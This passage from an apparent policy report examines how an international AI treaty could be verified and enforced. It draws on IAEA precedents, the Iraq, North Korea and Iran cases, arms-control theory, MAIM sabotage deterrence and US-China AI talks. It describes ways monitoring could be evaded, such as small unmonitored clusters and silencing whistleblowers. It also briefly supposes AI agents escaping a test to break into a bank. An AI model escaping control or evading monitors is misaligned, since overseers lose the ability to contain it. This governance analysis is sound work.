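| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they have run | Limited versions exist; 2 to 5 years for secure new chips to replace enough old ones |
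| Network taps | Attached devices sample the data passing between chips | 1 to 3 years for secure add-on hardware; the strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and inspectors rerun parts of declared jobs | Under 2 years to recognise training from power use; a trusted data centre might take longer |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to set up |
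| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, satellites and intercepted messages | In use already |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that the registry and the first counts of chips would take less than a year, and that joint monitoring of data centre exits would take less than two years.

Using several layers helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would have about an 88% chance between them, which is more than the 78% needed in the game described earlier when winning the race alone was worth 10. But whistleblowers, interviews and spies all depend on somebody talking, so a government that kept its staff silent could defeat all three at once, and the chance of detection would then be closer to 50%.

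Security features built into chips would reveal the most about how a party used the chips, but such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If the features in 4 million H100 chips proved faulty, replacing the chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices attached to the chips would avoid that expense, but each government would suspect the other of hiding spying or sabotage equipment inside them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on simple, published designs and take apart a random sample of devices to check them.

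Rivals have developed monitoring methods together before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this Joint Verification Experiment with helping later arms control agreements.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, expects governments to be able to verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort, which they have not yet done. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by the engineering firm Amodo after the employees' letter of July 2026, describes a pilot system for rerunning work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded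 team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies would benefit from a market for verification, but their descriptions are modest. Scher and Thiergart's estimates date from November 2024, and two years later much of the wait they describe remains.

The methods that depend on people could start soonest, but AI may weaken them. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer researchers who might talk, though some people would still have to build and maintain the data centres. If AI does nearly all AI research by 2028, as leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected, whistleblowers could become less useful by the time the technical tools are available.

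### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP can be turned into a number of chips and days. Suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100, and that a training run uses 40% of that capacity. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one chip completes

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day.

Dividing 10^24 by this number gives about 29,000 chip-days, so a run at the ceiling would take 1,000 chips about a month or 100 chips most of a year. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a 16-chip cluster would need about five years for the same run.

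This is a demanding standard for inspectors. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant for thousands of chips working for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the draft's ceiling. Baker and colleagues are therefore cautiously optimistic about verifying a looser limit than the one MIRI proposes, and some of their methods might miss a run that slightly exceeded MIRI's limit.

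Better algorithms make the task harder every year. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if the compute a model needs falls to a third each year, as the MIRI draft also assumes, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. The next table applies that rate to a model that needs exactly 10^24 FLOP when an agreement begins, assuming chips get no faster.

| Years after the start | Chip-days needed | With 1,000 chips | With 100 chips | With 16 chips |
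|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 5 years |
| 1 | 9,600 | 10 days | 3 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 3,200 | 3 days | 1 month | 7 months |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1 day | 11 days | 2 months |
| 4 | 360 | 9 hours | 4 days | 3 weeks |

After four years, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could produce in three weeks what would once have taken it five years. Negotiators could keep lowering both limits, but inspectors would then have to visit universities and small companies, and perhaps eventually check ordinary people's computers. The draft's ban on some research is meant to slow this decline. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced work, so that governments could prepare defences before the same abilities became cheap.

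### What the IAEA tries to detect

The IAEA also has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it must detect the loss. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that they are not the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium for its own purposes.

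The time limits depend on how much work remains before the material could go into a weapon. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) estimates that turning plutonium metal into finished bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days. Starting from plutonium in used reactor fuel takes one to three months, and starting from low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve. The agency's standard goals are to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The limits can be longer for countries where the agency has found no sign of undeclared activity. Even the one-month goal is a compromise, since a well-prepared country could shape plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days.

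When inspectors check material accounts, they plan their samples to give either a 90% or a 20% chance of detecting a diversion. In the earlier game, a 90% chance would be enough to make cheating unattractive even when winning alone was worth 10, but a 20% chance would not be enough in any version. These percentages apply only to material that a country has declared, not to the agency's chance of finding a secret plant. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme that inspections of its declared material did not detect.

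An AI inspectorate could set similar goals, with chip-days in place of kilograms. Suppose a country declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000. Inspectors who checked for 230 randomly chosen chips would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If they did this every month, they would probably notice about when the hidden chips finished a run at the ceiling. Two years later, 111 chips could do the same work in a month. To keep the same 90% chance, inspectors would have to check for about 2,070 chips each time, nine times as many.

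The IAEA has never had to adjust its inspections at anything like that rate. Its 2022 glossary uses the same significant quantities as the 2001 edition. Moore estimates that halving the figure for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, and says the cost makes any change politically charged for an agency that is short of money. An AI agency that had to vote on a lower threshold every year would have the same argument each time.

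False alarms would also be a burden. The IAEA usually accepts at most a 5% chance that its statistical tests will indicate missing material when none is missing. If an AI agency tested 200 data centres a month to the same standard, it could expect about ten false alarms a month. A rival government might take any of these as evidence of cheating, while the government being inspected might see it as harassment.

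### When inspections reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments rarely limit weapons mainly because transparency conflicts with security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may show it how to attack the other. The 1946 dispute over inspecting the Soviet Union involved a similar conflict.

Their model has one country that might arm in secret and another that is watching it. Without any inspectors, the first country will keep a deal only if

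δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the watching country can offer as a reward. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching country detects it if it has not yet succeeded. G is what the arming country gains from having the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of the programme, and δ measures how much the arming country cares about the future. The left side is the reward that country risks losing, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

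In an example with invented numbers that ignores δ, if λ is 0.2, G is 50 and k is 2, the temptation is worth 8. The country will comply if the chance of detection is at least 25% when S is 20, or at least 75% when S is 10. Inspections raise the chance of detection, but if they also expose weaknesses, the watching country could win a conflict with smaller losses. Peace would then save the two countries less, so S would fall. Inspections that halved S in this example would have to triple the chance of detection just to offset that loss. The watching country might also decide to break the deal and use what it had learned.

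Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They conclude that it did so because it feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown how weak its forces were, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. Limits on large warships were more successful because spies could count the ships. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could count without the other's help, and the two agreed to inspections only where both thought them fairly safe.

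The theory explains the record well, although leaders who don't want an agreement can also use fear of espionage as an excuse. It is often hard to tell from their papers whether the fear was sincere. For AI, the theory suggests that negotiators should look for facts that inspectors can check without learning much else.

### Ways to reveal less about AI

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, without having to open the missile.

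Counting AI chips also reveals little. It shows roughly how much computing power a country has and where, but not how its models work. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Limiting the connections between groups of chips reveals little more than counting them does.

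Rerunning a company's training is riskier, because inspectors need its code and data. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in a jointly guarded data centre. The inspectors would supply and secure the computers, while the inspected country would control everything that left the building, which might be only a "pass" or "fail" result. If this worked, inspectors could confirm that a model was legal without learning how to build it. But each government would have to trust chips that the other might have tampered with, and Scher and Thiergart warn that solving this could take years of joint work.

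AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a way to start without such technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, visit data centres and read, but not alter, the companies' code, messages and records of computing jobs. AI agents could help them search. Inspections could begin quickly because companies already keep most of these records. Inspectors could also enforce rules that cannot be enforced by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing research unsupervised. They would look for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips each side had declared.

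This is a good answer to people who say verification must wait for new technology. Scher and Thiergart make the same general point, that more physical access can often replace missing technology. But the scheme makes the conflict between transparency and security as severe as it could be. The article argues that AI companies' secrets leak anyway, through spies, cyberattacks and staff who change jobs. That may be true of many research ideas, but a government can still refuse to hand everything over. The article also compares the scheme to counting warheads in Siberia and North Dakota. Inspectors there counted weapons without seeing their designs, whereas an inspector reading a company's code would see the design itself.

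Inspections would also reveal more about the leading country's technology than about its rivals'. If American companies are ahead, Chinese inspectors would learn more in San Francisco than American inspectors would in Shenzhen. Plan A would reduce this problem by requiring companies to publish their methods, which would leave inspectors fewer secrets to steal. The MIRI draft, by contrast, restricts dangerous research, so its inspectors would have to look for the very knowledge it is most meant to keep from spreading.

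Some Chinese experts also want checks rather than assurances. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that rivals can cooperate before they rebuild trust, as they did in Cold War arms control. Dong adds that Beijing cannot separate a testing system built on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that outsiders cannot check. An inspection system that relied on one country's chips, models or tests would probably meet the same suspicion.

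### What would remain unchecked

The methods above are much better suited to large data centres than to small ones. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave out most small-scale use, partly because monitoring it would intrude on people who pose no threat. That is sensible while dangerous work needs thousands of chips, but as algorithms improve, more of that work can be done at the scale they leave out. Small undeclared sites are also the hardest to find, and inspectors could not rule them out completely.

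Research on algorithms leaves few physical traces. A few people can develop a new idea with modest experiments, so inspectors would rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that governments would strongly resist detailed checks on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors would be least welcome.

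The size of a training run, even when inspectors can measure it precisely, may not show how dangerous a model is. A developer can make an existing model more capable with further training, or by giving it more computing power when it works on a problem. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, while AI researchers have no comparable test to show in advance that a system will cause harm. An agreement could therefore limit training and still miss a dangerous system.

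Most of these checks cannot cover models that the public has already downloaded, but inspectors could still monitor the large data centres needed to run millions of copies at once or to train a much stronger successor.

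## Whether violations could be stopped or punished

Inspectors who found a hidden data centre would have no power to close it. They would report it, and governments would have to decide what to do. In the game described earlier, cheating stops being worthwhile once the other country is likely enough to notice and react in time. If inspectors notice 90% of violations but governments act in time on only half of those, the chance of a timely response is 45%. That is enough to deter cheating if winning the race alone is worth 4, but far below the 78% needed if it is worth 10.

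Governments can respond to a violation in six main ways. The table gives a nuclear example of each. Most of the Iranian dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026).

| Response | Who decides | How long it has taken | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public finding | The IAEA's board of 35 countries, by vote | Iran: 37 months after an exile group exposed its secret sites | A majority of the board |
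| Loss of benefits | The board, or whoever supplies the benefit | Iran: the board cut technical help within three months of the first UN sanctions | A majority of the board, unless a supplier acts alone |
| Export cuts | Each exporting government | India: Canada halted nuclear shipments four days after the 1974 test | Nobody, but other exporters can fill the gap |
| UN sanctions | The Security Council, with at least nine votes out of 15 | Iran: 52 months after the exposure | Any of the five permanent members |
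| Sabotage | One government, in secret | Iran: probably years of preparation for the Stuxnet computer attack | Only the target's own defences |
| Force | The Security Council, or a country that claims self-defence | Iran: Israel attacked the day after a formal finding in 2025 | A veto prevents UN approval, but countries attack without it |

Responses that needed many governments to agree took years, while single governments cut exports or attacked within days. A single government can also impose sanctions quickly, and American sanctions hurt because banks almost everywhere need dollars. But a government acting alone follows its own interests, so a violator with powerful allies may face very little punishment.

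### The veto and the right to leave

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council decision to impose sanctions or authorise force, so each can protect itself and its friends. Baruch wanted to remove the veto over atomic penalties in 1946, but it is still in place.

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) gives examples from the chemical weapons treaty. In 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's privileges for breaking the treaty, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the treaty organisation's governing council, but inspectors did not open an official investigation.

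The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way round the Security Council veto, known as "snapback". Any participant that accused Iran of a serious breach could force a vote on whether to continue the relief from UN sanctions. A single permanent member could veto the continuation and so restore the sanctions, even if the other four objected. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned 30 days later.

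However, China and Russia joined Iran in telling the Security Council that Britain, France and Germany had no right to use snapback, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). They were still disputing it in September 2026. An AI treaty could copy snapback, with penalties that take effect unless the parties vote to block them. This would make it harder for a powerful ally to shield a small violator, but it couldn't force China or the United States to apply penalties they rejected.

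A country can also escape its obligations lawfully. Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Many governments would not join a security treaty without such a clause, but it allows a country to build up nuclear skills and equipment as a member and then leave. The same clause could be worse in an AI treaty, because 1,000 chips could complete a training run at the MIRI draft's ceiling about a month after the obligations ended. Negotiators could require a departing country to return chips received under the treaty, or agree that other parties may respond as soon as it gives notice.

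### Iraq and North Korea

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site, at Tuwaitha, and found its declared fuel in order, but they had no right to search nearby buildings where Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment. This secret programme had grown after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and some historians think the attack made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb.

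After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the ceasefire terms gave inspectors far greater powers, including the right to go anywhere, and a defector helped them understand what to look for. In the summer of 1991, a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired into the air. The IAEA then supervised the destruction of the programme and removed the last weapon-usable uranium by early 1994.

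Inspectors disarmed Iraq, but only after a coalition had defeated the country in a war over Kuwait. Governments agreed to stronger inspections in 1997 but added no new penalties. Iraq also shows that governments can ignore reassuring findings. In March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

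Inspectors in North Korea did their job well, but it made little difference. In 1992 their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council within weeks, but the Council only urged the country to reconsider its withdrawal.

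The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex in 1994 but negotiated instead, because it feared a war that could devastate South Korea. North Korea had already suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one day before it was due to take effect. It now froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring, and the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors in return. The freeze lasted about eight years and achieved more than any penalty did.

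The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 again announced its withdrawal. It argued that it needed to give only one day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council the next month. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed broad sanctions five days later. In the 45 months between the withdrawal and the test, governments could not agree on anything that would stop North Korea.

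### Iran

Iran is the longest test of nuclear enforcement, and governments have tried almost every response. In August 2002 an exile group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had hidden from the IAEA, some of which the US government already knew about. Inspectors visited in February 2003. The IAEA's board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, partly because Iran had agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, after Iran resumed some enrichment work.

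The Council had passed six resolutions by 2010. Iran kept enriching uranium, but sanctions eventually helped bring it to the 2015 deal, in which it accepted limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, but Iran kept to the limits until July 2019. By then it had received much less than it had bargained for, and the remaining parties could not make up the difference.

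Inspectors gradually lost access after 2021. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach again, for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. It delayed reporting the breach to the Security Council so that Iran would have a last chance to cooperate. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 21 June.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In March 2026 the US director of national intelligence testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment. But the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By the agency's last estimate, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That contains roughly 260 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. Iran's foreign minister says the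 enriched uranium is under the rubble, but inspectors have not been able to check.

A second American and Israeli attack, on 28 February 2026, started a wider war. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) explains that in June the two sides signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute the uranium on site, with IAEA supervision. Fighting resumed two weeks after the deal was announced. The IAEA's board reported the 2025 breach to the Security Council in September 2026, about 15 months after finding it.

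In November Iran was still refusing to let inspectors into the bombed sites, and the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The IAEA had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the 2025 attacks began. It still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran's security chief has also repeated that the enriched uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

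Iran blames the attackers for the loss of monitoring. Its ambassador to the IAEA said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The complaint is partly fair, since inspectors were working in the country until it was bombed, though Iran had restricted them for years before that. Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT in September (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)). A member of parliament's security committee replied that senior officials had ruled this out, and said Iran should leave only once it had a weapon, according to Veto, an Egyptian news site (2026). A country that followed that advice would already have a weapon when it gave its three months' notice,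 so the notice would come too late for other countries to prevent it.

Military force stopped Iran's known enrichment faster than sanctions had, but it left the world knowing much less about Iran's most dangerous uranium. Whether the use of force worked depends largely on where that uranium is.

### Lessons for an AI agency

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025) during the first strikes on Iran. He observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions, yet Iran was being bombed. He still favours an AI agency, which could assure everyone that competitors were meeting basic safety standards but could not settle what to do about a country that refused to follow them.

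Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. An agency overseeing AI might easily track the ten largest data centres but struggle to track the largest thousand. It might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up automated research. Governments that want to avoid a confrontation could use such doubt as a reason to wait.

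The 2015 deal was meant to keep Iran about a year from having enough material for a bomb, so that others would have time to react to a breakout, a rapid move past the agreed limits. Nobody knows yet how long the equivalent would take in AI. Brundage thinks some crucial changes might take hours or minutes, though the most dangerous work could also take months.

Wasil is less worried about violations. Wasil argues that compliance rises and falls with politics, so an AI agreement should aim to gain time for safety research, perhaps a few decades, rather than to last forever. Plan A has a similar aim. The argument is reasonable if a lapse does limited damage. Iran broke the 2015 limits for six years without building a bomb, because building one would have taken further steps. But if one forbidden training run could produce a superintelligence, even a brief lapse might be too long.

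### Powerful violators, private companies and copied models

The nuclear cases all involve countries much weaker than those trying to restrain them. With frontier AI, the United States and China are the parties most able to break an agreement, and each has a veto. The MIRI draft would use export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of forbidden projects. These measures could work well against a third country if Washington and Beijing agreed, but they would be much harder for either to use against the other. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China restricted exports of rare earths that American factories need. Both backed down from the highest tariffs about a month later.

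Companies add another difficulty because a treaty binds only states, so each government would have to pass a law applying the treaty's limits to its companies. Domestic enforcement is probably the strongest part of the system where a government wants to comply, since a regulator or court can halt a project within days and prosecutors can charge the people responsible. A government that doesn't want to comply can ignore violations. In 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day and never let foreign investigators question him. If a Chinese or American company broke an AI treaty, the other country's government would similarly have to guess whether its rival had failed to notice the violation, tolerated it or ordered it.

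Because nobody can recall every copy of a model, governments would have to act while a forbidden training run was still going on. They could have very little time before a breakout became decisive. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran took 30 days, after years of dispute about whether Iran was complying. In 30 days, 1,000 chips could finish a training run at MIRI's proposed compute ceiling.

An AI treaty would therefore need to settle some responses in advance. It could, for example, require a government to cut power to a suspect cluster within hours and keep it off during an investigation. If the alarm were false, a company would lose some computing time, which is much easier to put right than a mistaken air strike. This would work against a company or a careless government, but not against a government that was itself cheating, since it would leave the power on.

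### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If no council can restrain the two strongest countries, they might restrain each other by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

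They argue that a superintelligence project would threaten other countries whether its builders kept control of it or lost it, so rivals would disable it before it was finished. Rivals would begin with spying, then covertly tamper with training data, model weights or chips. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb it. In the most extreme case, they might threaten targets beyond the data centre. A government that expected all this would have little reason to start such a project.

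Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the situation between the leading AI powers, because data centres are easy to damage. Nobody can currently protect a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.

Critics doubt that the threats would be carried out. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could disable a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, especially if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear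 programme in the early 1960s. But it never did so, and China tested a bomb in 1964, which partly supports the critics.

Sabotage also tends to delay a programme more than stop it. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) similarly expect deterrence to slow AI but not halt it permanently. A few months' delay may still be valuable if governments use it to negotiate.

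Detecting violations is a more basic problem, because satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing. Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which would help to hide an attack, but a government that blames its own engineers for the failure will not be deterred. A government might also mistake a software fault for sabotage and retaliate against its rival.

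The danger of escalation grows as security improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. This conflicts with other safety work, which relies on the same defences to keep criminals from stealing a model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a government might even accept a risk of nuclear war if it thought a rival's AI threatened its survival. Despite their doubts, Rendall and colleagues agree that this is possible, particularly if an AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

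Deterrence also requires each government to know what would provoke an attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that countries' red lines on AI are unclear, and asks whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says the United States has no clear strategy for deterring attacks on AI systems, which it calls a significant gap. It recommends a short public statement backed by a detailed secret policy. Some vagueness can discourage a rival from approaching a red line, but with AI, either side might cross a line before learning that it exists.

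Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as an alternative to long treaty negotiations, and they think countries would break a treaty that wasn't backed by the threat of force. Yet keeping MAIM stable would require much of what a treaty contains. Governments would have to agree on a series of escalating responses, promise not to fortify data centres, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose joint off-switches. Their precedent for preserving mutual vulnerability is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

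MAIM is therefore more convincing as a way to enforce a treaty than as a replacement for one. A treaty would define which training runs were forbidden, and its inspectors could show that a suspicious data centre was harmless before anyone attacked it. The threat of sabotage could persuade a government to admit the inspectors. But sabotage would still be a bad response to small or doubtful violations, which inspectors would probably find most often.

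### Agreements that pay each party to stay

Nobody has to punish a country that gains more by keeping an agreement than by breaking it. The economist Scott Barrett modeled such agreements in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his model, an agreement is self-enforcing when no member can gain by leaving and no outsider can gain by joining. When cooperation would achieve the most, such an agreement often includes only a few countries, because each has so much to gain from letting others bear the cost. An AI agreement that depends mainly on two countries is less exposed to this problem than a climate agreement.

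The 2015 deal with Iran fits the theory quite well, because it had to keep suiting both governments. Iran complied while it expected relief from sanctions, and the United States left after an election brought in a president who thought the deal gave Iran too much for too little.

Ongoing benefits make cheating less attractive even if inspections stay the same. Suppose, in the earlier game, that a country caught cheating also loses benefits worth 2 points. Inspectors then need to catch only 20% of violations in time, instead of a third. If winning alone is worth 10, they need to catch about 64% instead of 78%. The supplier must be able to withdraw the benefits, as it can with online access to models.

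A threatened punishment also has to be worth carrying out. In the game, the victim of cheating does better by racing too, so a violator would believe a threat to race. The violator has less reason to fear sanctions that would hurt the victim more than they helped. But answering a violation with a race would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, so the parties would want a milder response to use first.

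Governments would cooperate more easily if they knew where the danger began. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of volunteers pay into a common fund to avoid a shared catastrophe. When the players knew how much was needed, most groups succeeded, because each player could see that holding back would ruin everyone. When the amount was uncertain, players gave less and cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did much less harm. The MIRI researchers say that nobody knows what size of training run would be dangerous, so an AI agreement would begin with the kind of uncertainty that made cooperation collapse in the experiment.

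## Whether the United States, China and others would agree to be bound

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a legal obligation to limit AI. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. So far they have agreed to talk about AI and, according to the American side, have reached a political understanding about its use in war.

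### The dialogue and the incident channel

The White House published its account of the September summit late on a Friday night, and China published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (a September 2026 article) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, "related to AI" |
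| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese accounts are almost identical, except for the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence". In a statement carried by Xinhua, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and China kept using "AI". The disagreement is minor, but it would have to be settled before anyone drafted a treaty, because a limit on "super intelligence" could apply to every chatbot or to no existing system, depending on how the term is defined.

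Something similar happened in May, when the two governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability" at a summit. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their summaries of the summit and found that they meant different things by the term, with Washington presenting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine.

Chinese and US officials held the first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether they held the session due in November. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither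 China's summary of their meeting nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a separate session of officials.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

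The channel for reporting incidents could be useful even if the talks produce no agreement. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese bank, the Chinese government might easily mistake it for an American attack. A quick message could prevent retaliation. But a government that reports an accident also reveals what its models can do, so it may prefer to keep quiet and hope that nobody traces the break-in. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report or what a warning would contain. The public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel.

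### The understanding in Shenzhen

After the November summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from the interview, one that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

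The second version is much narrower, because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had ordered the operation. Even the first leaves open whether a person must approve each strike or only supervise the system. Neither side has explained how the arrangement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

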